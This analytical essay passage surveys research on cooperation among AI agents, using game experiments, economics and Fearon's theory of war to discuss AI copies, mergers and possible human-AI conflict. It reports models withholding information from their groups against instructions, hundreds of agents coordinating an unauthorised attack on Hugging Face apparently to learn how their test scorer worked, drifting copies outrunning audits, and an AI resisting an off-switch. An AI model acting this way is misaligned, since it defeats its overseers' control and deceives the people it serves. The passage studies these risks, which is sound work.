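A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

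To find the cause, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. The notes that agents wrote before acting also contained explicit decisions to withhold information. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both tests, and much of this was due to incompetence.

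The test is less conclusive for o3-mini. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17 per cent of the maximum when software sent the requests. The volume of automatic requests may have confused it, and similar confusion could explain some of the apparent withholding by other models.

The experiments gave their agents different goals, which helps to separate the explanations:

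| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | What went wrong | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, fishery | Own income over many months | Many models emptied the lake | They did not understand the consequences |
| Li and Shirado; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Several reasoning models contributed little | They pursued their own payoff |
| Tewolde and colleagues, one-shot games | Own points | Newer models defected | They followed the prompt |
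| Yadav and colleagues | Revenue of the whole group | Some models shared too little | Withholding in some models, incompetence in others |

The second row is open to some doubt, because a game with points may lead a model to collect as many as possible even if nobody tells it to. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that intelligence is enough, because a capable model had clear instructions to help and nothing to gain by refusing.

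Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the task, while a small payment for each piece of information shared did more for models that had withheld it.

### Contracts and mediators

Most of the work by Tewolde and colleagues concerns what happens when selfish agents can make arrangements with each other. In one version, agents could sign contracts that moved points between them. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets none. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2 points. Each player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

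In another version, agents could let a mediator play for them according to a published plan, for example to cooperate only if everyone had delegated the decision. The researchers also tried repeated games with the same partner and games with changing partners whose past behaviour was visible. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the six models achieved on average. The last column shows the result after a simulated competition in which models with higher scores became more common:

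| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner, repeated rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners with a visible record | 32% | Not tested |
| Changing partners with a more detailed record | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition removed the more cooperative models when agents had no contract, mediator or lasting partner, but it removed the models that cooperated badly when they had one of these arrangements. In Turchin's theory, conquest between groups is needed to preserve customs that disadvantage individuals. Conquest was unnecessary here because the arrangements made cooperation benefit each agent.

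More capable models also made better use of the arrangements. With a mediator, GPT-4o obtained 24 per cent of the possible gain, while Gemini 3 Flash obtained 87 per cent with reasoning and 85 per cent without it. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's argument that capable minds can invent institutions to settle their conflicts. But the software enforced every contract without using any of the agents' resources, and the farmers of Mesopotamia had no such enforcer.

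### Seven hundred agents with a common aim

Greater capability helped agents foresee when a lake would run out of fish and use contracts well, but it also helped some see when free-riding would benefit them. Their goals affected how they used that ability. A GPT-4o agent with a selfish prompt endangered a fish stock that other GPT-4o agents had sustained, and o3 completed few tasks for its group until it no longer had to choose whether to share.

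Agents can also cooperate well for a purpose that the people in charge of them never approved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the software that scored their test worked.

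The agents coordinated on a far larger scale than in any of the games, and they did so without permission. Like Cortés and his men, they worked together against the wishes of those they were supposed to serve, so more cooperation among them would have made the principal-agent problem worse. The event is weaker evidence about the effect of intelligence, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and the published figures include no comparison with weaker models in the same situation.

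## AI copies with one goal, and bargaining between rivals

Companies often produce more cheaply as they grow, yet most eventually stop growing. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees want different things, so a company has to monitor them, audit their accounts and guess which reports to believe.

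Dai expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to remove most of these costs. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AI, and every copy tried to do what the chief executive wanted, no copy would scheme for promotion or hide a mistake to protect its bonus. The company could therefore grow far larger than any today. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. Bostrom had already noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for its competitors to bribe.

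### Shared goals or higher intelligence?

Dai argues that the gain comes from shared goals. His example is a monopolist who would like to charge each customer slightly less than the most that customer would pay. Customers have a reason to understate that maximum, so she sets one price for everybody. Suppose a machine costs £5 to make and she charges £10. A customer who would have paid £8 goes without, and £3 of value is lost. If buyer and seller were copies serving the same person, the buyer could say what the machine was worth and get it. Making both cleverer would not help while their interests differed, because the buyer would still gain by understating what the machine was worth.

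An invented example compares the effects of ability and shared goals on a company's size. Each worker adds £100 of output a day, and each pair of workers costs the company 10p a day in coordination. With n workers there are about n²/2 pairs, so the daily surplus is

100n − 0.1 × n²/2

The surplus is largest at 1,000 workers, where one more would add as much to costs as to output.

| Change | Output per worker | Cost per pair | Best size |
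|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | 10p | 1,000 |
| Workers produce twice as much | £200 | 10p | 2,000 |
| Workers share one goal, and conflicting interests had caused 90% of the costs | £100 | 1p | 10,000 |
| Workers share one goal, and conflicting interests had caused 10% of the costs | £100 | 9p | 1,100 |

Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the difficulty of coordination comes from conflicting interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the post with him, at first doubted that the share was large. At the big companies where Shah had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination was worth the trouble. Shah came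 to think that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Hanson had told Dai that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, so Dai kept some doubts, and none of the three offered a measurement of the share.

### Do copies share a goal?

Copying an AI does not guarantee that the copies want the same thing. If an AI's goal is to earn as much as it can for itself, each copy will want the money for itself. The fishermen in the GovSim experiment were copies of a single model, and many groups of them emptied their lake. Dai's company needs copies that all serve one person, and current models don't do this reliably. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, some agents withheld information from their copies even though the prompt told them to maximise the group's revenue.

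In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a large group of AIs, perhaps copies of one original. They pass on what they learn and can do much more together than any one could alone. He compares them with humans, whose power over chimpanzees came from a shared culture rather than any single mind.

Ngo's collective is less united than Dai's company. Its members cooperate because they have incentives to, and each may have ambitious goals of its own. Ngo therefore expects the collective to pursue any one goal less single-mindedly than a single AI of equal ability would, although competition between members could still push the group into dangerous behaviour. The collective might be hard to retrain, because when a team does badly, its trainers may not know which member to correct. An agent that is learning a useful skill can also get in the others' way at first, which lowers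 the team's reward and so trains the agent to stop trying.

Copies that start with the same goal may also drift apart as they learn from different work. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that an owner could reset an AI to an earlier version, which no emperor could do with a governor. But someone has to notice the change first. Suppose copies whose goals have drifted get hold of extra computers, and their number grows by 10 per cent a month. If audits then catch and reset 5 per cent of them each month, their number still grows by 4.5 per cent a month (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). If audits catch 20 per cent, it shrinks by 12 per cent a month. The owner of ten million copies would presumably need other copies to do the auditing, and those might drift too.

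### Hayek's case against central planning

Even perfectly loyal branches may know things their headquarters does not. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot who could never report all of it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI removes this objection to central planning.

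They think it could do so by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and by processing far more data than a human manager can. A simple version existed in the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples.

In their model, a headquarters deals with N local managers but can process information about only K of their branches. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

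λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

λ is the factor by which coordination with other branches multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that the manager could obtain without headquarters. With 100 similar branches and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort at least 2.4 times as valuable if headquarters can process 50 branches, and at least 1.2 times as valuable if it can process all 100.

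This result supports the first view, because the capacity to process information is a kind of intelligence, and more of it lets an organisation grow without any change in people's interests. But the formula also includes interests, as part of α. A café manager who owns her oven and shop has more reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she can still use what she learns if she falls out with headquarters. So local ownership has an advantage even when headquarters can process everything. Dai's copies would remove this advantage too, since they would study local tastes whoever owned the shop.

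The evidence so far concerns ordinary information technology. In American retailing, firms with a single shop accounted for about half of sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Cheaper transport and imports probably also helped the chains, so the shift can't be attributed to computers alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why some decisions would stay local. People still handle rare situations better than machines, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human to decide. AI would also make the economy more complicated, giving central planners more to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect transformative AI to bring much more centralisation.

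### Merging instead of trading

The copies discussed so far have had one owner. AIs with different owners or goals would have to deal with one another in some other way. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Trading means haggling over terms and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but makes it harder to ensure that employees serve the company. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursued a combination of their goals. The new AI would have no employees with interests of their own, so merging might suit AIs better than it suits companies.

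Suppose that two AIs want the same two building sites and score them as follows:

| Site | Value to the first AI | Value to the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| By the river | 8 | 2 |
| On the hill | 3 | 6 |

If the two AIs fight for both sites with even chances of winning, the first expects a score of 5.5 and the second 4, before subtracting any losses from the fighting. A merged AI that gives their scores equal weight uses the river site for the first AI's purpose and the hill site for the second's. The first then scores 8 and the second 6, so both do better than by fighting.

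The weights do not have to be equal. If the first AI's scores receive more than two thirds of the total weight, the merged AI uses both sites for the first AI's purposes and the second AI gets nothing. Each AI would therefore bargain for a larger weight, and would have a reason to exaggerate what it could win by fighting. Merging could make an agreement self-enforcing, but only after the AIs had agreed on the weights.

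In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would remove Hanson's reason for hoping that advanced robots would respect human property, which was that they would need the same laws that protect it.

### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Wars between states raise the same bargaining problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when war destroys things both sides could have kept.

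In a simple example, two states dispute a resource worth 1 in every period. They value each period at 95 per cent of the one before, so the resource is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, in total. The winner of a war takes all of it, but each side loses 0.05 per period by fighting, or 1 in total. With even chances, each expects 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 from war. A peaceful division leaves the full 20 to share, so any split that gives each side more than 9 is better for both. Hatred or greed alone does not explain why they miss such a deal, since a greedy state would also prefer 10 from an equal split to 9 from war.

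Fearon finds two convincing explanations that do not require anyone to be irrational. (He thinks a third, that some prizes are impossible to divide, is possible but less persuasive, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal.)

One explanation is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead the other to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japanese forces. Telling the Russians about Japan's chances would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

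In the example, a state that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of victory would refuse anything less than 15. If its opponent thought the chances were even and demanded at least 9, their demands would total 24, but there is only 20 to divide.

The other explanation is a commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings helped the students at Warwick, but they do not help here because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. States are in this position when attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 to either state, and no division of 20 can give both of them 11.

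These explanations do not predict when a war will start. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also leaves out leaders who, like Hoffman's kings, enjoy the benefits of war while others bear its burdens, although he considers such cases very important in practice.

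### A rival that is about to grow stronger

A change in power can also create a commitment problem. Suppose the two states are equally strong now, but one of them would win a war 80 per cent of the time from the next period on. The rising state could then expect 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 from fighting, so it would not keep any agreement that gave it less. The declining state would get at most 5.

The rising state's best offer today is the whole resource for the current period and a promise of 5 from then on. This offer is worth 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75 to the declining state, while fighting now, when the chances are still even, is worth 9. The declining state therefore attacks, although both sides know all the figures and neither makes a mistake.

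An equal split for ever would have given each of them 10. The rising state might sincerely want to promise this, but once it was stronger it could get 15 by breaking its word. Fearon accordingly traces preventive war to the lack of a credible promise and not to the growth of a rival as such. Smaller changes are less dangerous:

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Best credible peace for the declining state | Fighting now | Result |
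|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.55 | 9 | Peace is possible |
| 70% | 7.65 | 9 | War |
| 80% | 5.75 | 9 | War |

The speed of the change also matters. To match the 9 that the declining state expects from war, the rising state would have to give it 4.25 in the first period, when the resource yields only 1. But if the rising state's chance of winning grew by one percentage point per period over 30 periods, the declining state's value of fighting would fall only from 9 to 8.8 by the next period. A transfer of 9 − 0.95 × 8.8, or 0.64, would then keep the peace in the first period, and later transfers would be smaller.

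Foresight makes this war more likely. If both states valued each period at only half of the one before, the whole resource would be worth 2. Fighting now would be worth 0.9 to the declining state and the best credible peace would be worth 1.25, so it would choose peace, taking the resource for this period and not worrying much about the next.

### Could AI make promises believable?

Assadi discusses several ways more capable minds might remove both of Fearon's causes of war. AI assistants could handle negotiations too complicated for people, and reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show how determined a leader was. Cryptographers already have zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else.

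If states could prove their strength without risk, they might all end up doing so. The strongest state would reveal its strength to get better terms. Others would then assume that any silent state was weaker, so the next strongest would also gain by revealing its strength, and so on down to the weakest. But a state has reason to stay silent when the proof would give away something an enemy can use. The United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without making them easier to find. An attack that relies on an unknown flaw in the enemy's software is worthless once the enemy has seen it. States could agree to disclose everything at the same moment, but each would have to trust that the other had left nothing out.

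In the example of the rising state, both sides already knew the chances, so proofs of strength would not have prevented the war. The rising state needs a way to bind itself to an agreement. It could put money in escrow and lose it if it broke the agreement, a scheme that Assadi takes from proposals for environmental treaties. To make the equal split credible, the deposit would have to be worth at least 5 when the balance of power changed, the amount the rising state would gain by breaking its word. That equals five periods of the resource's yield, and someone would have to keep it where a state that had just become much stronger could not seize it.

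Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement whatever their makers later want. Assadi gives a good reason for caution, a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winner's program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

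Assadi doubts that AGIs will solve the problem by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If future AIs are scaled-up versions of today's, their code may be about as hard for them to read and alter as our brains are for us. Technology may also end up favouring deception over openness.

Dai notes that an AI whose owner can shut it down or change its behaviour seemingly can't merge with one that has no such owner. An owner's control also makes an AI's promises less reliable. If a government can rewrite its AI, rivals can trust the AI's promise only as much as they trust the government's. An AI that could make irrevocable commitments would be a more reliable partner for rivals, but its owner would have given up control over it. The loyal copies Dai describes therefore don't settle the quarrels between their owners.

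### War between humans and AI

Most of this reasoning applies whoever the rivals are. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies it to a possible future in which AI systems are about as powerful as we are and have goals that conflict with ours. He argues that such a conflict would be unusually hard to settle by bargaining.

The two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and people might refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent. Power could also shift suddenly, for instance if AI systems began to improve themselves. Fearon argued in later work, which Goldstein cites, that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change, so sudden jumps in ability are the greatest danger. Some of the obvious compromises would also change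 the balance of power. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

Goldstein also worries that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back has an expected value of 0.4q, where q is the chance that the enemy also holds back, while total war has an expected value of 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Holding back is therefore better only if q is above one half. Obvious lines, such as a coast, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, have often helped human armies reach that level of confidence. An AI might have no territory and no civilians, and its computers might be in human cities. However well both sides reasoned, they might not find a line that each expected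 the other to respect.

His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, trade between humans and AIs, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that both sides could respect. These ideas are speculative, and some are risky, since a territory would also give AIs a base from which to fight. A more immediate problem is that the companies and governments that build AI would have to agree to limit its growth.

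### Competition that nobody chose

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they won the fights over territory and farming spread. He imagines a similar process among digital minds. If owners kept copying and modifying the most productive ones, the minds' goals might gradually change until the minds steered the world somewhere no owner had intended.

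He sees three ways to stop such a process. A world government, like Bostrom's singleton, could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Independent groups could coordinate without one, as the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s, when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors.

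An evolutionary future seems unavoidable if all three are missing, so the probability that they are all missing is a lower limit on the probability of that future. For example, someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both at 50 per cent. The product is 21 per cent, before allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. The inputs are guesses, but anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

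One country could establish a world government by conquest if its economy suddenly outgrew all the others. Assadi notes that industrialisation took Britain from about 1 to about 15 per cent of the world economy, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 to perhaps 95 per cent. That is too high, since the same growth relative to everyone else would take it to about 75 per cent, though that might still be enough for conquest.

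Dai thinks a country could gain such a lead by putting its whole economy under copies of one AGI, perhaps serving a single leader, and that others would then have to follow. Shah objected that countries seldom disappear because they are inefficient, so economic competition alone might not force others to do the same, though he agreed that military competition would. Dai himself cautioned that many Western intellectuals, also relying on theory, once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets. But a rival government that believed Dai would be in the position of the declining state, with a reason to act before the change was complete, without waiting to see whether he was right.
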